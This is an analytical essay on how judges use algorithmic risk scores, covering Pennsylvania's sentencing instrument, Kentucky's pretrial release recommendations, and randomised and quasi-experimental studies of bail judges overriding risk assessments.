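Suppose two judges each sentence 100 people, 22 of whom have a form with a notation recommending additional information. Neither judge looks at the notation. The first orders a report on everybody, and the second never orders one. Their override rates, calculated from the forms, would be 0% and 100%, even though the notation changed no decision in either court.

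The commission also learns nothing about the instrument's mistakes from the judges' silence. If a judge rejects a score because an earlier conviction is recorded wrongly, someone can correct the database, but a judge who has never found the notation can't report an error in it. The regulation requires courts to record whether they received and considered the additional information in each case where the form recommends it, but a judge who couldn't find the notation was presumably not filling in that part of the form personally.

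### How much fifteen interviews can show

Interviews are good evidence of why judges didn't use the instrument, because a court file couldn't have revealed that they didn't know where to look or that they disliked the reports themselves. But interviews are a poor way to estimate how many judges used it. Even in a random sample, 2 users out of 15 would be compatible with anything from about 2% to 40% of judges using it.

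The sample wasn't random. It covered five of the state's 67 counties, and colleagues referred some of the judges. Pruss thinks it probably overstates use of the instrument, because judges interested in risk assessment are more likely to agree to discuss it. Some judges refused an interview on the grounds that they didn't know about the instrument, which gives her view some support. She also discloses that she contributes to activism against such technology. This might have affected how she interpreted the answers, though it is unlikely to explain why a judge would say they had never heard of the instrument.

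The commission's own initial analysis in 2021 also found that judges had not changed how often they ordered presentence reports, and that the instrument had had no impact on sentencing, according to Pruss, who doesn't give the numbers. The commission had earlier found that judges ordered reports in fewer than a third of cases. If they had ordered them for 30% of people in every band, full compliance would have raised the overall share to about 45%. Even a rough analysis should have detected a rise that large, but it could have missed a small change, especially with the pandemic disrupting the courts.

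Neither source shows that judges would have used the earlier versions. The April 2018 draft would at least have made them aware of the instrument by requiring them to announce the risk band in court. But it would still have recommended reports that many of them didn't want.

### What the judge could question once the score was gone

Loomis's judge could see the COMPAS scores but not how the company had calculated them. Pennsylvania's arrangement is almost the reverse. The judge's form doesn't show the score, but the commission publishes the factors, the scales and the reoffending rates, so a defence lawyer could use the tables to work out her client's score from his record.

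A man whose correct score is 4 might get a 5 because of an error in his conviction record. He would then move from the low band to the typical one, and his form would show "NA" instead of "Additional Information". The November 2018 summary would have listed the factors behind the score, giving his lawyer a chance to spot the error. The final form gives her no particular reason to check, because "NA" looks like the absence of a result. The judge can't give weight to his low risk either, since nobody has told her about it.

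A judge can reject the advice to order a presentence report, but not for a reason connected to the defendant's risk. She doesn't know whether the commission thinks the defendant is unusually safe or unusually dangerous, let alone why. She can only evaluate whether presentence reports are generally worth the delay, and most judges had decided that long before.

### The case for withholding the number

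The commission removed the score largely because of the Pennsylvania Bar Association, whose delegates had voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the instrument. The association argued that judges didn't need to see the risk assessment if the aim was to give them more information. It said a judge might guess whether a score was high or low, but "the lack of a concrete number would be less prejudicial to defendants".

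There are good reasons to keep the score from judges, since they can't be swayed by a number they never see. In the Carnegie Mellon figures, the high-risk label was wrong for almost half of the people who received it. Despite a printed warning, Loomis's judge cited a high score as a reason for refusing probation, and in the sentencing experiment by Skeem and colleagues, risk information made judges harsher towards a poor defendant. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser who had campaigned against the instrument, said after the vote that the final version would be "considerably less damaging" than the early ones.

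However, the commission adopted only half of the association's idea. The association had proposed that probation offices prepare the reports on their own initiative, which would have required a change to the rules of criminal procedure. The judge would then have received the extra information without interpreting a notation. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation* only encourages courts to set up procedures for preparing the reports. In practice, the judge had to decide whether to order a report without the information that might have persuaded her to.

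Hiding the number spares the 4% of people in the high band a damaging label, but it also withholds a helpful one from the 18% in the low band, whom the instrument was partly meant to help. The students' proposal to use only the low-risk predictions might have served both groups better. Judges would soon learn that a missing label means the person is not low-risk, but about four in five people would have no label, so judges could infer little about any one of them from its absence.

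The form does not keep risk scores out of the courtroom. In some counties, presentence reports already include a more detailed assessment, the Ohio Risk Assessment Instrument, so a judge who follows the advice to get more information may receive a different risk score.

### The instrument's status since 2024

Pennsylvania has not abandoned the instrument. As of January 2025, the Pennsylvania Code still directed courts to use it, and in 2026 the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to have one. In September 2026, the commission's *Risk Assessment* page listed the instrument as effective since July 2020. The page gives no figures on its use, and the research it lists ends in 2019, before any court had used the instrument.

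The commission should have the records for a better study, because courts must send it a form for every felony and misdemeanour sentence. It could compare people who scored 4 with people who scored 5, much as Stevenson and Doleac did around Virginia's cut-off. If judges order reports equally often for both groups, the notation is still having little or no effect. Counting only how often flagged defendants got a report wouldn't be enough, as the example of the two judges shows.

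## Kentucky: release as the default recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants

Kentucky's reform concerned bail decisions, in which judges decided whether a person awaiting trial had to put up money to leave jail. It matters for sentencing because in June 2011 the state changed what judges should do about a risk score without changing how officials calculated it. Virginia introduced its score and its recommendation together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of telling judges who is low-risk from the effect of telling them what to do. In Kentucky, judges could hear a defendant's risk band before the recommendation existed.

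### What changed in June 2011

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment used twelve yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or get arrested again. Albright (2025) lists the points for each question in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. For example, a defendant with another case pending (7 points), an earlier failure to appear (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) scored 13, which was in the moderate band. An earlier felony conviction would have added 1 point and put the defendant in the high band.

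A pretrial officer calculated the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The judge heard the charges, a description of the incident and perhaps the risk band, but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes. The defendant wasn't on the call, so he couldn't correct any mistakes.

| Score | Band | Before June 2011 | From June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
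| 0–5 | Low | The officer could mention the band | The officer had to give the band; the default was release without money bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | The officer could mention the band | The same default, but the judge had to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring |
| 14–24 | High | The officer could mention the band | The officer had to give the band; there was no recommendation |

Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant, either on a promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing unless the person breaks its terms. But this duty applies to a defendant who "poses low risk of flight" and is not likely to endanger others, and the text doesn't mention the risk assessment. A judge could therefore find that a defendant was riskier than the assessment suggested, and the duty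 to release would no longer apply.

Albright writes that judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The section of the statute that created the default does not impose this duty. It does give defendants who stay in jail a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, and a judge who refuses to allow the credit must give reasons in a written order. Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result in presumptive probation*, which covers some drug charges, also requires judges to document their reasons for refusing release. For most defendants, then, the duty to explain a departure seems to have come from another rule or from practice on the calls.

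The current Kentucky Revised Statutes name the risk assessment and require judges to consider it along with other factors. As of January 2025, the section still required judges to give written reasons only when they refused the jail credit. In December 2025, the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) had a draft bill that would make the default depend on the charge as well as the defendant's risk.

### Release rates after the reform

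About 90% of the defendants in Albright's data had low or moderate scores, but before the reform judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, so the legislature was asking them to accept much more risk than before.

Most judges didn't come close to following the recommendation in every case. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, calculate that full compliance would have raised the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level.

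Judges changed their bail decisions more than that. The Intercept (2020), citing Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform. The two results differ because defendants can also get out by paying bail. If most of the defendants newly released without money bail would have paid it anyway, the reform saved them money but didn't free many more people. Judges may also have set higher bail for other defendants, which would have offset some of the gain.

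By early 2016, more than half of that 13-point increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". That is plausible, but Kentucky also replaced its risk instrument with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, which may account for part of the later decline.

Some judges released more than 70% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37% of them, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time, even though the statute required judges to order release by default.

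### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Albright examined how much of the change in bail decisions came from the recommendation itself. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences.

She first compares defendants with low or moderate scores, who gained a recommendation in June 2011, with those with high scores, who didn't. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a starting level of 31%. This increase of about 50% was her headline result in earlier versions of the paper.

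The 15 points also give a rough estimate of reliance, as defined in the opening section. Out of 100 low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, judges would have set money bail for 69 without the recommendation. Assuming that the recommendation made no judge harsher, judges changed their decision for 15 of those 69, or about 22%, and still set money bail for the other 54.

The latest version treats the 50% as an upper limit, because the reform also made officers tell judges the risk band. If some judges hadn't been hearing it before, they received a new prediction and a new recommendation together. To separate the two, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 points more likely than those just above to get release without money bail before the reform, and 12.7 points more likely afterward, an increase of 6.2 points.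 The earlier gap existed partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because fewer of the defendants just below the cut-off had felony convictions.

Some of the 6.2 points could still come from judges who were hearing the band for the first time. Let $R$ be the effect of the recommendation, $L$ the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and $\omega$ the share of cases in which judges already used the band before the reform. Then

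$$R+(1-\omega)L=6.2$$

Albright estimated $\omega$ from the cut-off between low and moderate, where the band changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, so $\omega$ is about $7.9/9.9=0.8$. Before the reform, the gap at the higher cut-off was 6.5 points, so $L$ is at most $6.5/0.8$, or about 8.1. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. Just above the higher cut-off, 16% of defendants got release without money bail, so the recommendation increased that rate by roughly 30% to 40%.

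This range is probably too narrow because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated gaps. The pre-reform figures come from less than three months of data and are fairly noisy. The range also applies only to defendants close to the cut-off, so it doesn't correct the 50% figure for all defendants.

Albright also ran a simpler check on people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of 0. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label "low" should have given her almost no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which again suggests that the recommendation itself changed decisions.

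### Recommendations as cover for the judge

Albright explains this with a model of the blame a judge expects. If a judge releases a defendant without money bail and the defendant commits a crime, the public sees a mistake. If the defendant commits a crime after paying money bail, the judge at least tried to be strict. If he stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well outside. Detention still has some drawbacks for the judge, but her most visible mistakes come from leniency.

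In the model, the judge sets money bail when the expected blame for detention is lower than the expected blame for misconduct. Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if she sets money bail, and she would receive 2 units of blame if he did, so the expected blame is 1. If she releases him, he has a 15% chance of misconduct, for which she would receive 10 units, so the expected blame is 1.5. She therefore sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so she can say that she followed the law. If that reduces the blame for misconduct from 10 units to 6, the expected blame for release falls to 0.9 and she releases him, even though she still thinks his risk is 15%.

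Albright found that judges became more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before. This is what should happen if a recommendation reduces the blame on judges. On the rival view that a recommendation only informs the judge, it should have had no effect in Kentucky, because judges who knew a defendant's risk band already knew everything the recommendation could tell them about his risk.

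The result is good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but it doesn't prove that judges wanted protection from blame. Two other explanations also fit. Judges may have become more lenient because they took the statute's instruction seriously, or because they learned that the legislature considered a moderate risk acceptable, which isn't a prediction but could still persuade them. The effort saved by not giving a reason seems less likely to matter much, because saying "flight risk" on the phone takes little effort.

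The direct evidence that recommendations give judges cover is mostly anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. She also describes a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics faulted the prosecutor partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions before trial. A score can therefore also protect a judge who wants to be harsh. In Kentucky the recommendation favoured only leniency, but a judge who set money bail could still point to a "high risk" label.

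Protection from blame should matter most to judges who fear losing their jobs, and Kentucky elects its judges. Stevenson and Doleac contrast this with New Jersey, where governors who supported bail reform appointed the judges and jail populations fell sharply. New Jersey changed much else at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much it mattered how judges were chosen. If fear of voters does explain Kentucky's results, a legislature can offer judges some protection, but many Kentucky judges evidently didn't think it was enough.

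### White and Black defendants with the same recommendation

The recommendation didn't depend on race, but judges departed from it more often for Black defendants. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that the recommendation increased release without money bail among defendants with low or moderate scores by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants, from about 31%, and by 9.4 points for Black defendants, from about 30%. By these figures, judges still departed from the default for about 51% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants.

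Black defendants had higher scores on average, but that explains only part of the overall gap. If judges had always followed the recommendation and set money bail for everyone with a high score, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the racial difference in the reform's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of all races, so it doesn't necessarily mean that each judge treated Black defendants worse. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the reform, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less.

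It is unclear why judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the reform. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection if they are lenient. However, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural. Judges in cities might respond less for reasons unrelated to race, such as their caseloads. The latest version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis, so these results warrant more caution than the main finding. But a Black defendant with a moderate score was less likely to benefit from the reform, even if the reason was which judge decided the case.

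### Whether judges should also explain why they follow a recommendation

As Albright describes Kentucky's practice, judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. Many systems have a similar rule. Virginia, for example, requires written reasons for sentences outside its guidelines. One worry is that such a rule makes agreement the easy choice, because a tired judge can accept a recommendation without thinking about it, while a judge who has noticed something wrong has to defend her view.

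There is still a good case for the one-sided rule. Judges' reasons are most useful to collect when they disagree with the instrument. If twenty judges reject a "moderate" score because it ignores recent threats against a witness, the people who maintain the instrument learn what it is missing. Having to state a reason may also expose a weak one, as with the independent reasons that *Loomis* requires, and this could restrain prejudice. In Kentucky, the easy choice was release, and it is reasonable to ask for more justification for keeping an unconvicted person in jail than for letting him go.

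"Flight risk" provides almost none of these benefits. The instrument already estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court, so a judge who gives this reason shows only that she disagrees with the estimate. If she disagrees because he missed a court date before, she may be counting that fact twice. The practice also didn't prevent the racial difference in departures. Albright's data don't record what judges and officers discussed on the calls, so she couldn't check whether judges gave different reasons for Black and white defendants with the same score.

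A better rule would require the judge to name either the entry she thinks is wrong or a fact the score omits. To do that, she would need to see the points behind the score, not just the risk band.

The alternative is to require judges to give reasons whether or not they follow the recommendation, as the first draft of Virginia's 2025 statute did. The time needed would be manageable. Albright's figures imply that a one-minute explanation each time a judge followed the default would have taken roughly 400 hours a year across Kentucky, or three to four hours for each of the 114 judges who decided nearly all of these cases. The real total would be somewhat higher, since her sample leaves out some cases. But the explanations might be uninformative, since a judge can say "moderate risk, release recommended" as easily as "flight risk".

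A more serious objection to requiring reasons both ways follows from Albright's own theory. If the recommendation works because the judge can say that the legislature chose release, then she loses some of her protection from blame when she has to explain in her own words why this defendant is safe. Requiring reasons both ways might therefore make judges think harder but release fewer people. A legislature that wants independent judgement may accept this, but Kentucky's wanted a smaller jail population. Where the recommendation is detention or prison, the same argument supports requiring reasons both ways, because a duty to explain only departures protects the judge who follows the harsh recommendation and leaves the lenient judge to defend herself.

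A court could instead ask for reasons only when the recommendation changes the judge's mind. The judge would have to give a provisional decision before hearing the risk band, as with the provisional sentence suggested in the discussion of *Loomis*. This would be easy on a phone call, but it would create a record of each time a judge first wanted money bail for someone she then released. Few elected judges would give an honest provisional decision if a newspaper could print it after the released defendant committed a crime, so the court would probably have to keep these decisions confidential.

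## Two bail courts: whether judges who overrule the score decide better

Kentucky's judges overruled most recommendations of release, but Albright measured only how much the recommendations influenced them. Two studies of other bail courts have tried to measure whether judges' decisions were right, though neither covers sentencing. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases, and seeing it made no clear difference to the number of mistakes. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overruled the score seem to have made worse decisions than if they had always followed it.

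### The mistakes nobody can see

Nobody finds out whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, so a needless detention never shows up as a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision selects whose outcomes (the "labels") anyone can observe.

An easy way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated reoffending under Virginia's recommendations. But a judge may jail a man because he threatened a witness, which the score leaves out. He is probably more dangerous than the released people with his score, so the assumption makes the judge look worse than she is.

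The gap can be large enough to leave the question unanswered. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the study of the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if every jailed defendant would have misbehaved on release, to 98%, if every one would have behaved.

### Why bail allows a test that sentencing does not

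A sentence would be hard to evaluate even if every outcome were known, because the judge may have given mercy more weight than the predicted risk. But in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets bail judges consider only facts that bear on the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A judge who overrules the score should therefore be disagreeing with its prediction of that risk.

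A bail decision depends partly on how much risk the judge will accept, which is a preference rather than a prediction. Two judges can agree on every defendant's risk, and one may still release 70% of defendants while the other releases 95%. A fair test of skill has to separate that preference from the ability to pick the right people to release.

Earlier research gave some reason to doubt bail judges' predictions. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges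 want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. However, these studies compared judges with an algorithm and did not test what happens when judges receive its advice.

### The Dane County experiment

Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6 each, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A formula combined these with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return with no money paid. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believed their study, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect real judges' decisions.

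A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

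The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The available analyses use interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the total. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation. The other percentages in this table are calculated from its counts.

| | Score not shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
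|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the score recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the score recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time without having seen it, so most of the agreement in the second column would have occurred without the score. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If seeing it never led the judge to depart from a recommendation, it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the recommendation.

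The total amount of cash bail hardly changed, because the judge became slightly harsher when the score recommended cash bail and slightly more lenient when it didn't. Virginia's sentencing judges seem to have changed in much the same way, becoming more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Most of the change for women came from the 154 non-white women in the data, so that change may well be due to chance.

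### Counting errors that nobody observed

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In a false negative, the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested. In a false positive, the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have attended court and not been arrested if given a signature bond. Only false negatives can be observed directly, but the random assignment lets the researchers measure a change in false positives.

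Take two groups of 100 defendants, formed by chance, and suppose that 70 people in each would behave on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of those 70, so 18 get cash bail needlessly. With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 54 of them, and the number of needless bails falls to 16. A researcher sees the 52 and the 54 but not the 70. That is enough, because the difference between the groups is 2 whether the hidden number is 70 or 80. In the paper's notation,

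$$p_{01}(\text{with})-p_{01}(\text{without})=p_{00}(\text{without})-p_{00}(\text{with})$$

where $p_{01}$ is the share of all cases that are false positives and $p_{00}$ is the share in which someone gets a signature bond and behaves. This works only if showing the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, judges told defendants about their scores and the news changed how they behaved.

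The score produced no statistically significant change in either kind of error, for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. In cases where the score recommended cash bail, the researchers also found no evidence that the judge had become better at rejecting that advice for the right people.

The null result on 1,891 cases does not rule out an effect. For new crimes, the published counts show a drop in the overall error rate of about 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 9-point drop to a rise of more than 5 points. The researchers' own estimates adjust for the details of each case and should be somewhat more precise. A very large improvement was unlikely anyway, because if the score changed only about 6 decisions in every 100, it could have prevented at most 6 errors.

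### What the score would have done alone

The score alone did not set bail for any group of defendants in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate its recommendation for everyone and put bounds on the errors it would have made. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Following the score automatically would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white defendants. The researchers generally found no significant difference in how many people were released and then misbehaved.

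How bad this is for the score depends on how one weighs the two errors. For violent crime, the judge does better if a needless cash bail counts as at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent offence. Many people would put it much lower, and at those weights the data don't show which is better. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly ahead only if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. The score was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

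The violent-crime result also partly reflects how rare violent crime is. Under 6% of these defendants committed a new violent offence, so almost any extra cash bail counts as an error on that measure. A harsher rule will tend to do worse in this comparison even if it is good at identifying the few defendants who are dangerous.

The researchers then looked for the best rule for when to show the judge a score, using new crimes as the outcome. Their rule would show it only when the violence flag was on and the other scores were fairly high, and would have led to about one fewer error in every 100 cases. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older general-purpose language model, and asked it to set bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall.

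### The mid-Atlantic city

The city had built its own instrument, which scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of committing new crimes. Defendants who scored 6 for new crimes got a recommendation to detain, and all others got a recommendation to release. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, heard by 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The recommendations still affected their decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

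These override rates measure what happened to the defendant, which may differ from what the judge wanted. Defendants given money bail count as released if they pay it and as detained if they can't. If a judge set bail at an amount she expected a low-risk defendant to afford, and he couldn't pay it, the data would count her as overruling the recommendation.

The study uses the court's assignment of judges to get round the selective labels problem. The court sits day and night and judges work rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but release very different shares of them, from just over 70% to more than 95%. A lenient judge's cases show roughly what would have happened if a strict judge had released more people.

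For each judge $j$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but releases more or fewer of them than the official cut-off allows. A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

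To estimate the second rate, the researchers took everyone below a given score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share she released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% if the court released everyone the algorithm recommended for release, and 14.7% if it released every defendant.

### How badly the overrides went

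On average, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than releasing people at random. In the abstract of the published version, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% figure and still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

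The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall can still be right in many individual cases. The figure also compares judges who have the score with the score alone, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the score.

The estimates are quite uncertain. The standard errors give intervals of roughly 78% to 100% for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm and about 41% to 97% for the share who did worse than chance. But the main result held in several checks. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so the judges were apparently not trading off minor misconduct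 against serious misconduct.

The estimates imply, surprisingly, that the defendants who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. The rate was 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who got out, which is higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. The sampling error in the 14.7% alone would allow a rate for the jailed group as high as 20%, so the judges may have chosen better than the 9% estimate suggests. Releasing everyone would not have reduced total misconduct, because a slightly lower rate would apply to many more people.

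### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges, or around six, outperformed the algorithm. The researchers can't reliably identify which ones, but the differences in performance seem to be real. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When the earlier cases predicted that a judge would do 1 point worse than the algorithm, the judge did about 0.7 points worse on the later ones.

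The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and did not differ clearly from them in experience, gender, race, politics or legal training. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With so many traits compared and only 62 judges, that could easily be a coincidence.

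The better and weaker judges used the facts behind the score similarly but differed in how they used other information. Before the hearing, the judges had a report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes on threats or mental illness. Weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and gave too little weight to aggravating factors, which predicted more. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to order drug treatment or counselling.

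Weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. A judge might become stricter with everyone else after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, weaker judges said they gave more importance than better judges did to demographic factors, including race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

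These findings are suggestive at best, partly because the study's "high-skill" group includes any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of its members probably did worse too. Still, the results fit the usual argument for discretion, that judges see things the score doesn't reflect, though most judges in this city apparently drew the wrong conclusions from what they saw.

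Among white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, about a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm did. The judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer by this measure.

### Judges who follow release recommendations more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared judges by how often they followed a recommendation to release. About 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Judges' ages, their earlier occupations and the areas they represented explained part of this variation, but half remained unexplained.

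When judges departed from the recommendation, it was often because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the instrument did. They may have been counting the record twice, like the online participants in Green and Chen's experiment.

Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Yet the reoffending rate among all defendants assigned to each group of judges was the same, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that courts could release more people without harming public safety if the judges who seldom follow the recommendations followed them more often.

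Counting everyone assigned to a judge, whether jailed or not, avoids part of the selective labels problem. But the conclusion holds only if the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, and they may not have, because the judge's area helped to predict how often she complied. The mid-Atlantic data offer some support, since judges there who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates among those they released. The RAND result is a reason to doubt harsh overrides in particular, but it doesn't show that judges should follow recommendations to detain.

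### Why the two courts seem to disagree

In Dane County the score alone would have done worse than the judge, but in the mid-Atlantic city it would have done better than nearly all the judges. The studies may disagree largely because they set the cut-off differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that the algorithm released as many people as each judge did.

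The same judge and the same score can produce both results. In this invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released without bail.

| | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Score with the county's strict cut-off | 36 | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Score with the cut-off moved to match the judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |

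In this example, the judge does better on Dane County's test, with 33 errors to the score's 36, but the score does better on the other test, because misconduct among the 75 people released falls from 19% to 16%. The score ranks people better than the judge does, but the county set the cut-off for its recommendation too low. The published comparison doesn't show whether this happened in Dane County, because it didn't include a version of the score with a higher cut-off.

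Dane County also used a national instrument, while the city had built its own and tested it on local defendants. Dane County's judge had a police affidavit and could hear from both lawyers. The city's judges generally decided from the report before a hearing of under five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never present. If extra information helps judges overrule well, Dane County's judge was better placed to do so, and a judge at a contested sentencing hearing might be better placed still. The Dane County study defined a harsh decision as setting cash bail, even if the defendant paid and went home, while the city study defined it as actual detention.

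They agree on one practical point. Neither found that judges were generally good at picking out the cases in which the score was wrong.

### Testing the 2026 verdict on over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They think this should calm fears of automation bias. The findings from the two bail courts mostly support these conclusions, but some of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence is weaker than they make it sound.

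They report that judges in Dane County who saw the score followed it 70% of the time. In the 2024 version of the analysis, the figure is 75.5%, and 70% is the rate of agreement in cases where the judge did not see the score. The correction helps their case, if anything, because it shows that seeing the score raised agreement only slightly. They also describe the trial as reasonably powered, but it used only the interim data, and its margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest improvement or a modest harm.

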